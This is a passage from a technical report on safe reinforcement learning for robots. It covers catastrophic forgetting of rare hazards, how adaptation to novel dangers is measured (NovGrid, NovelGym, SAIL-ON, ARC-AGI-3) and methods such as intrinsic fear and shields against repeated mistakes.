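Liu and Feng point out that an agent that becomes safer meets fewer critical events, which makes further improvement harder. Meeting fewer of these events can also make the agent forget what it has already learned. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) gave an early demonstration of this forgetting with deep Q-networks in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, first released in 2016. A deep Q-network estimates the total future reward of each action in each state, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The network trains on experiences from a *replay buffer*, which stores recent steps and overwrites the oldest when full.

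After some catastrophes, the network assigns low values to the actions that led to them, and the agent starts avoiding the danger. New, safe experience then gradually replaces the catastrophes in the buffer, until nothing in the training data keeps those values low. Because the network uses the same parameters to estimate values for many states, training on safe states can raise the estimates for dangerous ones until the agent returns to them. Keeping all past experience only delays this, because catastrophes become an ever smaller share of the data. An agent that stores a separate value for every state in a table avoids this problem because updating one entry doesn't change the others.

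A larger penalty for catastrophes does not solve the problem either, because the penalty has no effect once the experiences that include it have left the buffer. The same problem is relevant to the human-intervention experiments of Saunders and colleagues, discussed later.

Lipton and colleagues designed a game called Adventure Seeker to show how easily this happens. A player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right, with positions from 0 to 1, and starts each episode between 0.25 and 0.75. Each turn, the player moves 0.01 to the left or right, plus some random noise, and receives a reward equal to the position. A player who goes past either end falls off, which is the catastrophe. A simple policy solves the game by moving right below some threshold and left above it. The deep Q-network quickly found a good policy and avoided falling, but as training continued, it collapsed into always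 moving right. Higher positions earn more reward, so experience from the safe part of the hill favours moving right, and the network can learn where to stop only from falls.

In Cart-Pole, a standard test in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, a perfect policy would never drop the pole. The deep Q-network instead settled into a constant rate of catastrophes.

### Keeping a separate memory of dangers

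Lipton and colleagues proposed a remedy called *intrinsic fear*, which adds a second network that learns to recognise danger. When a catastrophe occurs, the algorithm puts the last k states before it in a danger buffer and the earlier states of the episode in a safe buffer. The second network, or fear model, trains on equal numbers of states from the two buffers. It estimates the probability F(s) that a catastrophe will follow state s within k steps.

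A deep Q-network normally trains its estimate for an action towards r + max Q(s′, a′), where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate for any action there. Intrinsic fear changes this target to

r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′),

where λ sets the strength of the fear. Catastrophes are infrequent enough for the danger buffer to keep them all, so the fear model continues to train on them after they have disappeared from the ordinary replay buffer. The designers only have to recognise a catastrophe once it has happened.

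The penalty might make the agent too timid, but Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward it can lose. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the fear model is accurate, and an optimal policy is in a danger state with probability at most ε, then the policy that is best under the fear penalty loses at most λε of average reward. With ε = 1% and λ = 0.5, the value used for the Atari games, the loss is at most 0.005. With λ = 40, the value used for Adventure Seeker, the same ε would allow a loss of 0.4, a weak guarantee when the maximum reward is 1. A second theorem shows that the loss caused by errors in the fear model shrinks as the model trains on more examples, but neither theorem limits the number of catastrophes.

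In Adventure Seeker, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, results depended on how early the warning came. With a short fear radius, some agents survived for millions of steps while others had many catastrophes. In the bad runs, the fear model gave a warning only in the last five moves, too late to save the pole. A radius of 20 worked much better. Lipton and colleagues also tried replaying catastrophes more often without a fear model, but this worked no better than the ordinary deep Q-network. They suspected that the agent also needs to learn about the states leading up to a catastrophe.

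The results on three Atari games were less consistent. Agents with intrinsic fear earned more reward than ordinary agents in all three. They also had clearly fewer catastrophes, counted as lost lives, in Asteroids, but about as many in Seaquest, where they may have given up lives to score more points. In Freeway, the ordinary agent never earned any reward within the time limit, while the agent with fear learned quickly. This is evidence that intrinsic fear sped up learning, but not that it improved memory.

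In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) provide newer evidence that an agent's memory can depend on what its buffer still holds. They trained simulated cars for 500,000 steps on each of four parking tasks in turn, which differed only in the angle of the spaces. One algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), had a replay buffer of a million steps. It kept its skill at the first task until about step 1.25 million, when new data had overwritten half of the data from that task. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which discards its data after each round of updates, lost the first skill as soon as the second task began. So did a third algorithm, which learns a model of its environment.

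The networks were large enough for all four tasks. When Nolle and colleagues mixed the tasks during training, the agents learned them about as well as they had learned each task alone. Training on the tasks in sequence caused the forgetting. The researchers also tried *elastic weight consolidation* (EWC), which penalises changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier tasks, but it helped PPO only slightly. By the end of training, average performance on earlier tasks had fallen by 0.90 without EWC and by 0.76 with the best EWC settings tested, on a scale where 1 is complete success.

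In the running example, a buffer of a million steps would hold about 14 hours of one robot's experience, but the robot meets the hazard only once in 1,000 hours, so each encounter would be dropped from the buffer long before the next. Pooling doesn't help if the fleet shares a buffer of the same size, because a thousand robots would fill it in 50 seconds and the fleet meets the hazard once an hour. To hold 100 encounters, an ordinary buffer would need room for about 7.2 billion steps, while a separate danger buffer would need room for only 3,000, at 30 steps per encounter.

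### When conditions change but the safety rule doesn't

A robot may also break a rule that it had been following because something else in its task has changed. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, tested this on three simulated robots:

- The half-cheetah, a running robot with a front and a back leg, had to run as far as possible without exceeding 3.21 metres per second. Every million steps, it lost a leg or got one back.
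- The ant, a four-legged robot, had a limit of 2.62 metres per second. It lost its two front or two back legs, or got them back, every million steps.
- A robot arm had to turn off a tap, push a button and close a drawer without tipping over a coffee mug in the way. The task changed every two million steps, and the arm went through the sequence twice.

The researchers compared eight methods, running each with five random seeds. PPO was the ordinary method. Three safe methods (CPO, PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID) try to keep violations below a limit but have no special protection against forgetting. Two continual-learning methods have that protection but don't try to limit violations. One adds EWC to PPO, and the other mixes in old experiences from a buffer of five million steps.

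The researchers devised the last two methods to address safety and forgetting together. Safe EWC combines PPO and EWC, and subtracts five times the cost of any violation from the reward. CF-EWC leaves the reward unchanged and gives less protection to parameters associated with violations, so that the network can more easily unlearn unsafe behaviour.

In the table, "forgetting" is roughly the share of a method's improvement on a task that it has lost by the time it returns to that task. "Cost" is the total penalty for violations per visit to a task. Costs are comparable only within a column.

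| Method | Half-cheetah: forgetting | Half-cheetah: cost | Ant: cost | Arm: success | Arm: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.24 | 7,368 | 9,181 | 89% | 112,210 |
| CPO | 0.59 | 496 | 886 | 85% | 68,818 |
| PPO-Lag | 0.28 | 831 | 1,010 | 12% | 55,758 |
| CPPO-PID | 0.24 | 577 | 801 | 1% | 18,057 |
| PPO with EWC | 0.24 | 6,423 | 11,062 | 88% | 130,253 |
| Experience replay | 0.17 | 667 | ran out of memory | ran out of memory | ran out of memory |
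| Safe EWC | 0.18 | 393 | 312 | 14% | 25,014 |
| CF-EWC | 0.22 | 6,294 | 11,209 | 79% | 126,259 |

In the training curves that Coursey and colleagues examined, violations rose for all methods at the start of a new task, although the safety rule stayed the same. CPO's violations spiked when the arm first switched from the tap to the button, and again when the button task returned.

The first spike does not necessarily show forgetting, because CPO may never have learned a general rule about the mug, only movements towards the tap that happened to avoid it. The second spike is better evidence of forgetting, because by then the arm had practised the button task for two million steps, or 4,000 episodes, and had spent another four million steps on the drawer and the tap. Unlike the falls in Adventure Seeker, the mug had never disappeared, and it was between the arm and its goal in every task.

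Safe EWC avoided these spikes, but it completed only 14% of the arm's tasks, compared with 85% for CPO. Part of its good record probably comes from doing less, since an arm that seldom reaches for the button has fewer chances to tip the mug. CPPO-PID had the lowest cost on the arm but almost never succeeded. When a method rarely succeeds, its success rate also has little room to fall through forgetting. The arm's costs varied so much between tasks and seeds that, for CPO, the standard deviation was larger than the average.

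Safe EWC did better on the two running robots. It had the lowest cost on both, and its reward was similar to that of the safe methods. Experience replay also had a low cost on the half-cheetah, but it earned only about a quarter of PPO's reward, which suggests that its robot seldom broke the speed limit because it ran slowly.

CF-EWC did little to prevent violations. Allowing a network to forget parameters associated with unsafe behaviour does not teach it to behave safely. In another test, the researchers moved Safe EWC's penalty from the reward to the loss function, the quantity that training minimises. The cost on the half-cheetah rose from 393 to 6,423. All the reported results then exactly matched those of PPO with EWC, which suggests that the penalty had no effect. This would happen if the penalty did not depend on the network's parameters.

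Two assumptions make the experiments easier than many real deployments. First, the algorithms knew when each task began and ended, which EWC needs to decide when to record the important parameters. A warehouse robot isn't told when the floor becomes slippery. Second, the constraints were soft, so the methods only had to limit violations on average. A robot that must never hit a person cannot make up for a spike of violations with a safer period later. All eight methods also learn mainly from fresh data, so the study does not show how an algorithm like SAC would have done.

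### When a long-trained network learns more slowly

Loss of plasticity makes it harder for an agent to learn a new danger, unlike catastrophic forgetting, which affects dangers it has already learned. *AltNet* (2025) offers a practical test: a network has lost plasticity if further training improves it less effectively than it would a freshly initialised network. The precise cause of the loss is unknown.

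Reinforcement learning is especially vulnerable to plasticity loss, according to *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025), because an agent's changing policy changes the data it collects even when the environment stays the same. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) trained SAC agents on three simulated control tasks with different amounts of noise in their observations and actions. Noise could speed up plasticity loss in harder tasks but help preserve plasticity in easier ones. The loss was most pronounced early in training. In the hardest noisy settings, however, the main cause of failure was instability in the agent's value estimates rather than a gradual loss of plasticity.

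Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, found that loss of plasticity in PPO also depends significantly on exploration, meaning how widely the policy varies its actions. Developers who restrict exploration to keep a machine safe may therefore change how well it can learn later.

Larger networks seem to keep their ability to learn for longer. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) repeatedly trained language models on a cycle of eight languages, using five billion tokens (short pieces of text) from each language before moving to the next. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on a ninth language, Vietnamese, and measured how quickly it learned. At first, the earlier training generally helped the larger models learn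 Vietnamese faster. Eventually, models of every size tested, from 5 million to 314 million parameters, began to learn it more slowly.

The number of language blocks before this decline began grew approximately as P^0.83, where P is the number of parameters, so doubling a model's size delayed the decline by a factor of about 1.8. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues extrapolate that the decline would begin after about 1.8 trillion tokens in a model with a billion parameters. They also found a decline in three smaller models that trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so it can happen without abrupt changes in the data. The effects were small, often a few per cent or less, and the models were predicting text rather than acting. The study shows that size alone is unlikely to prevent the loss, but it doesn't show how many extra encounters an older robot would need.

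Developers can restore some plasticity by resetting all or part of a network. In Bordne and Biedenkapp's experiments, methods that preserve plasticity made learning more robust on the two harder tasks. But a reset can also erase skills, so a robot may then be unsafe until it has been retrained and retested.

K measured on a new agent may therefore be too low for one that has trained for years. Testing a copy of the deployed network alongside a new one would show whether the years of training change K.

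### How long the lesson lasts

Suppose the company in the running example trains its robots to handle the hazard, but later training erases the skill 1,000 hours after its release. With 1,000 robots and a 14-day delay, the fleet then goes through another interim period of 436 encounters before it has a working policy again. If this keeps happening, the fleet is unprepared for about 30% of its encounters, or about 2,660 a year. At a 1% chance of harm per encounter, about 27 of these cause harm each year, compared with about four in total if the robots had to learn only once.

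Only further training causes this forgetting, not the passage of time. If a company retrains between releases, a new version trained mostly on recent, uneventful data might lose a skill that the previous version had. A robot that updates itself continuously might lose the skill at any time between two encounters.

A claim that an agent learns to handle a danger in 100 encounters is therefore incomplete unless it includes how much training without the danger the agent can go through before it fails again. If a robot trains continuously and takes 72 million steps between encounters, it has to retain the skill through at least that much training to use it at the next encounter.

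## Measuring how many encounters a given agent takes

Theoretical bounds on K, the number of encounters that learning takes, are too loose to predict K for a particular neural network, so developers have to measure it. In the usual test, they train an agent until it masters one environment, change something in that environment, and track the agent's performance as it falls and recovers.

### The test procedure

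The test has five steps. The terms in italics come from *NovGrid*.

1. Train the agent in the original environment until its performance stops improving, and record that level.
2. Change the environment without warning, and test the agent before it has learned anything from the change. Its *resilience* is the margin by which it outperforms an agent that acts at random. The immediate drop is the level from step 1 minus the new level.
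3. Let the agent learn from one episode and test it again. The result is its *one-shot adaptive performance*.
4. Keep the agent running and learning until its performance settles. The number of interactions this takes is its *adaptive efficiency*. Despite the name, a lower number is better.
5. Record the final level, again as a margin over random action. This is the *asymptotic adaptive performance*.

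For a dangerous event, adaptive efficiency is an estimate of K, as long as the tester counts encounters. The tester should also count failures, because two agents may both settle after 100 encounters, one after ten collisions and the other after sixty.

The tester also has to decide in advance what "settles" means. Suppose the gap between the agent's current and final performance shrinks by 2% with each encounter. The gap falls to a tenth of its original size after about 114 encounters and to a hundredth after about 228, so choosing the stricter threshold doubles K.

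The kind of change also matters. *NovGrid* includes 11 ready-made changes in three groups. A *barrier* makes the best solution longer, as when a door starts to need two keys. A *delta* leaves the length the same, as when a different key opens the door. A *shortcut* makes the best solution shorter, as when someone leaves the door unlocked. Most new dangers resemble barriers, because the agent has to stop or go around them. One of the 11 changes makes the agent's actions unreliable, so it resembles a wet floor more closely than the lock changes do.

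### Results for agents that learn by reinforcement

In *NovGrid*'s own 2022 experiment, the one with the changed lock, a PPO agent moved around a six-by-six grid with two keys and a door. An agent acting at random never earned any reward there, so the PPO agent's resilience was its reward straight after the change, 0.05. After one episode of learning it earned 0.22. About 300,000 steps later it settled at about 0.8, which was less than it earned before the change.

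The agent could adapt only by continuing to train, so the experimenters offered its result as a baseline for methods designed to adapt faster, such as WorldCloner, discussed later. Even so, after a single episode the agent earned more than a quarter of its eventual reward. K would therefore be far smaller if the goal were a modest improvement than if it were the point where the reward levels off.

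The earlier estimate of 1,200 attempts at the door assumed that the average episode length stayed the same as in the original training. That average includes both the long, failed episodes of an untrained agent and the short ones of a trained agent, and the mix may have been quite different after the change. The agent made 600 attempts if episodes after the change averaged 500 steps, or 3,000 if they averaged 100. A tester can avoid this guesswork by logging the number of encounters as well as steps.

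*NovelGym* (2024) uses a similar procedure on a longer task. The agent has to craft a pogo stick in a small world modelled on Minecraft. Crafting it takes 13 steps, such as breaking a block of platinum and trading with another character. The experimenters measure the success rate before the change, the immediate drop, the time to adapt, the success rate afterwards, and the difference in how long the task takes before and after.

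The experimenters compared two kinds of agent. The *transfer* agents learned the original task by reinforcement over 4 million steps, then continued training the same networks after the change. The *hybrid* agents followed a plan based on a written description of what each action requires and achieves. When an action failed, they used reinforcement learning only until they reached a state from which the plan could continue. The experimenters also tested each kind with a curiosity module, which encourages exploration. The table shows the average number of time steps the agents took to adapt.

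| Change | Hybrid | Hybrid with curiosity | Transfer | Transfer with curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees can be cut only with an axe | 68,160 | 71,040 | 114,240 | 169,440 |
| Trading works only from one square away | 96,480 | 102,720 | 350,880 | 227,040 |
| Fences surround the trees | 66,400 | 69,120 | 701,760 | 854,400 |
| The crafting table is on fire | 252,000 | 263,520 | 127,200 | 372,960 |

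With the fences, the plain hybrid agent adapted more than ten times as fast as the plain transfer agent. *NovelGym* reports that the hybrids adapted faster to every change, but in its own figures for the fire, the plain transfer agent needed only half as many steps as either hybrid. The hybrids' advantage probably depends on how much of the old plan still works, because an agent whose plan still covers most of the task has little left to learn.

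The hybrids learned faster, but their solutions also seem to have taken longer to carry out. *NovelGym* treats a lower figure for the change in task time as better, and on that reading the hybrids' solutions lengthened the task more than the transfer agents' did in all four cases. That may be a good trade for safety, since a slow detour still avoids the hazard.

A fifth change exposed a weakness of learning only after a failure. The experimenters added a chest containing everything needed for the pogo stick, but the hybrid agents ignored it because their old plan still worked. They would likewise ignore a danger that did not interrupt the plan. For example, a robot that learns this way and crosses a wet patch nine times without slipping has no failed action to learn from.

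K can also vary a lot between runs of the same agent. For the change in trading distance, the plain transfer agent took 350,880 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 237,039. A developer who ran that agent once could easily get a figure half or twice the average. The plain hybrid's standard deviation was about 21,000, so a single run of it would have been more informative.

All these numbers are large for a physical machine. Even 66,400 steps would take nearly an hour of uninterrupted practice at 20 steps a second, with the obstacle present throughout. *NovelGym* notes that real-world robots rarely get that much interaction.

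### SAIL-ON: adapting with little experience

DARPA, the research agency of the US military, ran the SAIL-ON programme from 2019 to 2023 on agents that would have to adapt much faster. The agency's summary, *SAIL-ON*, mentions surprise moves by an adversary, changing weather and unfamiliar terrain as conditions the agents should cope with. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) describes how the programme tested them. It notes that reinforcement learning typically needs millions of iterations, which makes it impractical without large-scale simulation. It also contrasts SAIL-ON's agents, which had to notice and handle a change by themselves while running, with driverless cars, which improve when developers collect data from a fleet and release a new version.

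Ten teams designed agents and six other teams evaluated them. DARPA kept the two groups apart so the designers could not know which changes to expect. By the end, each agent had to handle eight types of change in three domains and a military one. The domains included Angry Birds, Monopoly, Minecraft and image recognition. Holder and colleagues illustrate the changes with examples from chess, in which the rooks and bishops swap places or captured pieces return to the board after a delay.

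In each trial, an adaptive agent worked through a series of instances, such as games, and the change came at a point the agent could not know in advance. A baseline agent, with no special ability to adapt, went through the same series. The evaluators then calculated two ratios. In these ratios, A is the adaptive agent's performance after the change, B is the baseline agent's performance after the change, and B₀ is the baseline agent's performance before it.

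- Reaction performance is A/B₀, the share of normal performance that the adaptive agent achieves after the change.
- Task improvement is A/(A + B). A value of 0.5 means that the adaptive agent does no better than the baseline.

Suppose the baseline agent won 80% of its games before the change and 30% after it, while the adaptive agent won 60% after it. The reaction performance is 0.75 and the task improvement is 0.67. Task improvement can make an agent look better than it is, because an agent that wins 2% of its games when the baseline wins 1% also scores 0.67.

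The evaluators calculated reaction performance over the first 10% of instances after the change and over all of them, and task improvement over the first 10%, the last 10% and all of them. Agents that adapt quickly score better on the early measures, but these scores do not give K, because the first 10% is ten games in a series of 100 and 100 games in a series of 1,000. The closest measure to a count of encounters was the number of instances before the agent reported a change, but this measures detection, and an agent can report a change long before it knows what to do about it.

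Holder and colleagues report the programme's lessons but not its scores, and three of those lessons are relevant to K. First, an agent's performance after a change did not depend directly on detecting the change accurately. Some agents were almost unaffected because their method never relied on what had changed, so their K was effectively zero. Second, being able to describe the kind of change did not significantly help an agent adapt. Third, the researchers found no clear way to predict how difficult a change would be, partly because the difficulty depends on the agent. K measured for one hazard is therefore weak evidence of what K will be for another.

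*Cognitive Agentic AI*, by Ghamati, Amirabdollahian and colleagues, tested a humanoid robot in a 30-minute session in which it watched people's activities and chose a suitable remark. It responded correctly 80% of the time. The study's "adaptation" is closer to recognition, because when an activity was new, the robot looked for a similar one it already knew. For example, it treated someone using a tissue as cleaning and someone lying down as sitting down. The researchers left activities with less than 60% similarity to anything familiar for future work. The 80% figure measures how well the robot matched new activities to old ones, but not how many encounters it would need with an activity that matched nothing.

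### ARC-AGI-3 and the change in general models

General-purpose language models changed the situation in 2026. The clearest evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small puzzle games that ARC Prize released that March. ARC Prize is a foundation that tests how efficiently AI systems learn. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to work out both by acting.

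The score depends on how many actions the player takes. In ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, an action is a move that affects the game, so thinking and using other software cost nothing. If a typical person completes a level in h actions and the AI system takes a, its score for that level is

(h/a)²,

up to a maximum of 1.15. A system that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and a system cannot reach 100% on a game without completing every level. The overall score is the average over all games.

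The human figures come from 458 members of the public, who each had one attempt at any game and had never seen it before. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, at least two people beat each game, though a typical person might not be able to beat them all. In the 25 games for which the foundation published full results, players finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or about 42%. All ten players beat the easiest game, and two of 14 beat one of the hardest. For each level, h is the median among the players who completed it, so people who got stuck do not raise it, and the agent is compared with a fairly capable beginner.

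Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best score by a leading model was 0.51% when ARC-AGI-3 launched in March, and had risen only to 7.78% by July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, on the adapted setup it used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Faisal (2026) gives the results as of early December in *ARC Prize 2026*. GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% on the adapted setup and 70.3% on the standard one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard setup with 81.2%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% on an adapted setup and 49.8% on the standard one.

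The two setups differ mainly in what the model remembers. On the standard setup, it carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it grows too long. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), these two features allowed an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to solve all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first on the standard setup. Developers who want to know how fast an agent learns should therefore test it with the memory it will have when deployed.

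These systems learn quickly because they can use a single observation without adjusting millions of parameters. The competition entry that Frieder (2026) describes in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* tries a few actions at a time to test a guess about the rules. It then records confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files, and it never trains its network on the games being tested. Zeng and colleagues' system writes the supposed rules of a game as a computer program and checks the program's predictions against what happens. Both resemble the learners in Littlestone's analysis, which permanently rule out possibilities. GPT-6 Astra likewise wrote compact logical rules for the games in its notes.

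### What the games show about physical danger

A model that completes an unfamiliar game on its first attempt has learned to handle a new situation in one encounter, though that encounter may include hundreds of actions. So not every agent needs the millions of iterations that reinforcement learning often takes. People used to be the standard example of fast learning. Holder and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which humans still outdid AI agents at adapting to changed physics in a game like Angry Birds. As measured by ARC-AGI-3, the best models now learn from fewer actions than people do.

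That result is about working out rules, and handling a physical danger requires more than that. The games do not advance until the player moves, whereas the emergency response of Maguire and colleagues' simulated car lasted 1.5 seconds. In the games, the same action in the same position always has the same result, so one trial can answer a question that might take dozens of trials on a wet floor. The player also sees the exact contents of the grid, without glare or a dirty lens. ARC Prize cautions that the games' fixed rules and goals do not represent the complexity of the real world.

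The ARC-AGI-3 score also counts a move that loses the game the same as one that wastes a turn. A good player may try something to see what happens, but near a stairwell, a single experiment like that could cause a serious fall. ARC-AGI-3 would be more informative about danger if it reported how many damaging moves a model made before it understood the rule. A model could take fewer actions than the median human and still make many damaging moves.

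An agent that keeps its knowledge of a hazard in notes retains that knowledge only if it has the notes at the next encounter. A fleet could copy one robot's notes to all the others within seconds, which would make D very short, but a robot that starts without the notes is as unprepared as before. The figures from *NovGrid* and *NovelGym* remain more relevant for a robot whose reactions come from a trained network rather than from a general model.

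### How a measurement can mislead

An agent may do well on a supposedly new event because its training data contained something similar. Holder and colleagues observe that the people who designed an agent have often also evaluated it, so the changes it faced were never truly unexpected. Keeping test material secret helps. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games and 7.8% on those that ARC Prize mostly withholds, though the two sets may also differ in difficulty. For a warehouse robot, someone outside the development team should choose the test hazards.

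Repeated attempts can also make K look too small. Zeng and colleagues reached about 99% on the public games, but if a game scored below 80, they ran it again with another model and kept the better result. This is a reasonable way to find out what a combination of models can solve, but a robot that has hit somebody can't redo the encounter, so a measurement of K has to include every attempt.

Counting time steps as encounters distorts the figure in the other direction, and so does the way these tests present a change. In *NovGrid* and *NovelGym*, the change is permanent, so the agent can practise on it without interruption. The robot in the running example spends about one step in 2.4 million on its hazard and trains on uneventful data the rest of the time. It may therefore need far more steps in service than in the test. The number of encounters it needs may differ too, because the network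 partly forgets each one before the next. A better test would mix the hazard into long stretches of ordinary work. If that takes too long at the natural rate, the tester can use several higher rates, such as one episode in ten and one in 100, and see whether K grows as the hazard becomes rarer.

A good average can hide rare failures, so the tester should score the episodes with the hazard separately. Even then, the success rate may level off while the risk is still unacceptable. In *NovelGym*, agents that counted as adapted had success rates between 92% and 100%. The fleet in the running example meets its hazard 8,760 times a year, so a settled success rate of 95% would leave 438 failures every year. Showing that the failure rate is low enough takes many more encounters than showing that it has stopped falling, and the later discussion of release checks gives the numbers.

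An agent can also later forget how to handle a hazard, as Coursey and colleagues' robot arm did, and a single test at the end of learning can miss this. An agent that keeps training needs to be tested again after a long period without the hazard and after each update.

Those later tests should also include the original environment. *NovGrid* scores an agent only on the changed environment, so a robot could score perfectly on avoiding wet floors while having forgotten how to dock with its charger. It might also have learned to stop at anything shiny, which the tester would discover only by sending it down a dry, polished aisle.

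## Choosing a way to learn from fewer encounters

If a developer finds that K is 100, meaning an agent needs 100 encounters to learn to handle a hazard, but even ten would be too many, several methods can reduce K. They differ in what the agent keeps from an encounter, such as a ban on one action, a corrected prediction or a written note.

A method that lowers K may also lengthen D, the delay before a new policy is in use. The fleet of 1,000 robots in the running example meets its hazard once an hour, so learning from one encounter instead of 100 saves 99 encounters. If the method takes more than 99 extra hours (about four days) to prepare, the fleet meets the hazard more times before the new policy is in use than it would have with the method that needs 100 encounters.

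### Forbidding a recorded mistake

The simplest approach is to record each catastrophic action and never repeat it in the same state. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, added this to PPO and called the result ShieldPPO. Whenever an action proves catastrophic, the algorithm stores the state and the action in a table. A *shield*, a component that blocks unsafe actions before the agent can take them, then checks the table before every move. It sets the probability of each forbidden action to zero and scales up the others. For example, if a car's policy gives 60% to carrying on, 30% to braking and 10% to swerving, and carrying on is forbidden, the car brakes with probability 75% and swerves with probability 25%. If every action in that state is forbidden, a default policy takes over.

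The agent learns each forbidden state-action pair from one catastrophe, so a state with three bad actions can still lead to three catastrophes. But the agent can't forget these pairs, because later training doesn't change the table. A fleet can also copy a new entry to every robot within seconds.

Shperberg and colleagues tested the method in LavaGrid, a small grid that an agent crosses to reach a goal worth 10 points. In about 94% of episodes the grid is safe. In the others, lava covers some tiles, and stepping on it loses the agent 1,000 points and ends the episode. The agent can't see the lava and receives only a code for the current layout, so it can't apply what it learns about one layout to another. Of the roughly 2 × 10²⁵ possible layouts, a few recur often and most will practically never appear.

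Over five runs, ShieldPPO quickly reached the best policy and never repeated a mistake, while every other algorithm repeated one within the first 200 episodes. Ordinary PPO usually learned to stand still, probably because it hit the same lava so often that the penalties outweighed the prize. A risk-averse method called WCSAC made fewer mistakes than ShieldPPO, but only because it hardly moved.

In another experiment, ten agents each faced their own series of layouts. With one shared table, they reached the best policy about ten times as fast as with ten separate tables, which is roughly the speedup perfect pooling would give, and they made fewer mistakes as a group. The table also helped when the goal could be in any of three corners, because lava is just as deadly whichever way the agent is heading. ShieldPPO found the best policy in that setting after 30,000 steps on average, while all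 the other algorithms settled on not moving.

These results depend on states that recur exactly. Two camera images are almost never identical, so a robot that looked up each image in a table would almost never find a match. A developer can round the states off, for instance by recording the robot's position to the nearest metre. But a robot that learns about wet floors one square metre at a time could need 10,000 accidents to cover a 10,000-square-metre warehouse. Recording only the aisle would take far fewer accidents, but after one slip the robot would avoid a whole aisle that may be dry the next day.

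A *learned shield* replaces the table with a classifier that estimates whether an action is safe, much as the fear model of Lipton and colleagues does for states. It can recognise a similar danger in a new place, but it can also block safe actions or let a recorded mistake through. Its training data can also be wrong, because the formula that Shperberg and colleagues give counts every pair missing from the table as safe, including deadly actions that no agent has tried yet. A *hybrid shield* would use the table for exact repeats and the classifier for everything else, so it would keep the guarantee against repeating a mistake and might prevent some new ones. Shperberg and colleagues tested only the table.

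A long table takes up memory and slows the search. One remedy is a Bloom filter, a compact way of storing a list that never misses a listed item but sometimes reports an unlisted item as listed. It can therefore block safe actions, but it never permits a recorded mistake. Another remedy is to delete the entries that have gone unused the longest. This would be a poor choice for a hazard that a robot meets once in 1,000 hours, because the entries for the rarest dangers would be deleted first.

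### Finding the action that caused the harm

A shield also has to block the right action. Suppose a robot turns onto an icy ramp, slides to the bottom whatever it does, and collides with something 30 steps after the turn. If the table forbids only the last action before the collision, and not the turn that caused it, the robot will turn onto the ramp again and crash again.

In LavaGrid, the environment showed the agent which action was at fault. In other environments, Shperberg and colleagues suggest working backwards through the accident in a simulator until a different action would have prevented it. If accidents are rare enough, experts can investigate them instead, as they do in aviation. Either investigation adds to D.

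A table that forbids every action that has failed once works poorly when outcomes depend partly on chance. Suppose braking on a wet floor fails one time in 20 and every alternative fails more often. After braking fails once, the table forbids the best available choice. Eventually every action will have failed once, and the agent will have no permitted action left. A ban after one failure therefore suits actions that nearly always end badly. For other actions, the agent needs to compare failure rates, which takes many more trials.

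### Correcting a model of the world

A ban removes one action without showing the agent a better one. If the agent has a *world model*, which predicts the result of each action, it can look for a better action by practising inside the model. *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (Balloch, Peng and colleagues, 2023) presents such a system, WorldCloner, which combines a PPO-trained neural-network policy with a world model made of readable rules.

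Each rule has a condition, an action and an effect. One rule might be that if the agent stands in front of the locked door with the yellow key, unlocking opens the door. The condition gives a range or a set of values for each feature, such as columns 2 to 6 of the grid. After each action, the program compares the result with its rules:

- If a rule predicted the result, nothing changes.
- If a rule has the right effect but its range is too narrow, the program widens the range.
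- If a rule predicted the wrong effect, the program splits its range around the exception and gives the exception its own rule.
- If no rule fits, the program creates one for exactly this case.

A single observation is enough to correct a rule, but learning is off during normal operation. It resumes only after the same rule has failed twice in a row, or after predictions have failed on more than two consecutive visits to the same state. Balloch describes the setting of two as a compromise between false alarms and missed changes. A robot with this setting would have to slip at least twice before it started to learn.

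The program then uses the corrected rules to generate imagined experience and trains the policy on 60% real and 40% imagined data. With a larger share of imagined data, the agent did not fully recover its performance.

The table shows adaptive efficiency, measured here as the number of real steps an agent needed to reach 95% of its final performance, averaged over three runs. DreamerV2 uses a neural network as its world model and trains its policy only on imagined experience.

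| Change | PPO | DreamerV2 | WorldCloner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | 2,250,000 | 530,000 | 980,000 |
| Harmless lava becomes deadly | 2,080,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,070,000 |
| Deadly lava becomes harmless | 139,000 | did not adapt | 83,000 |

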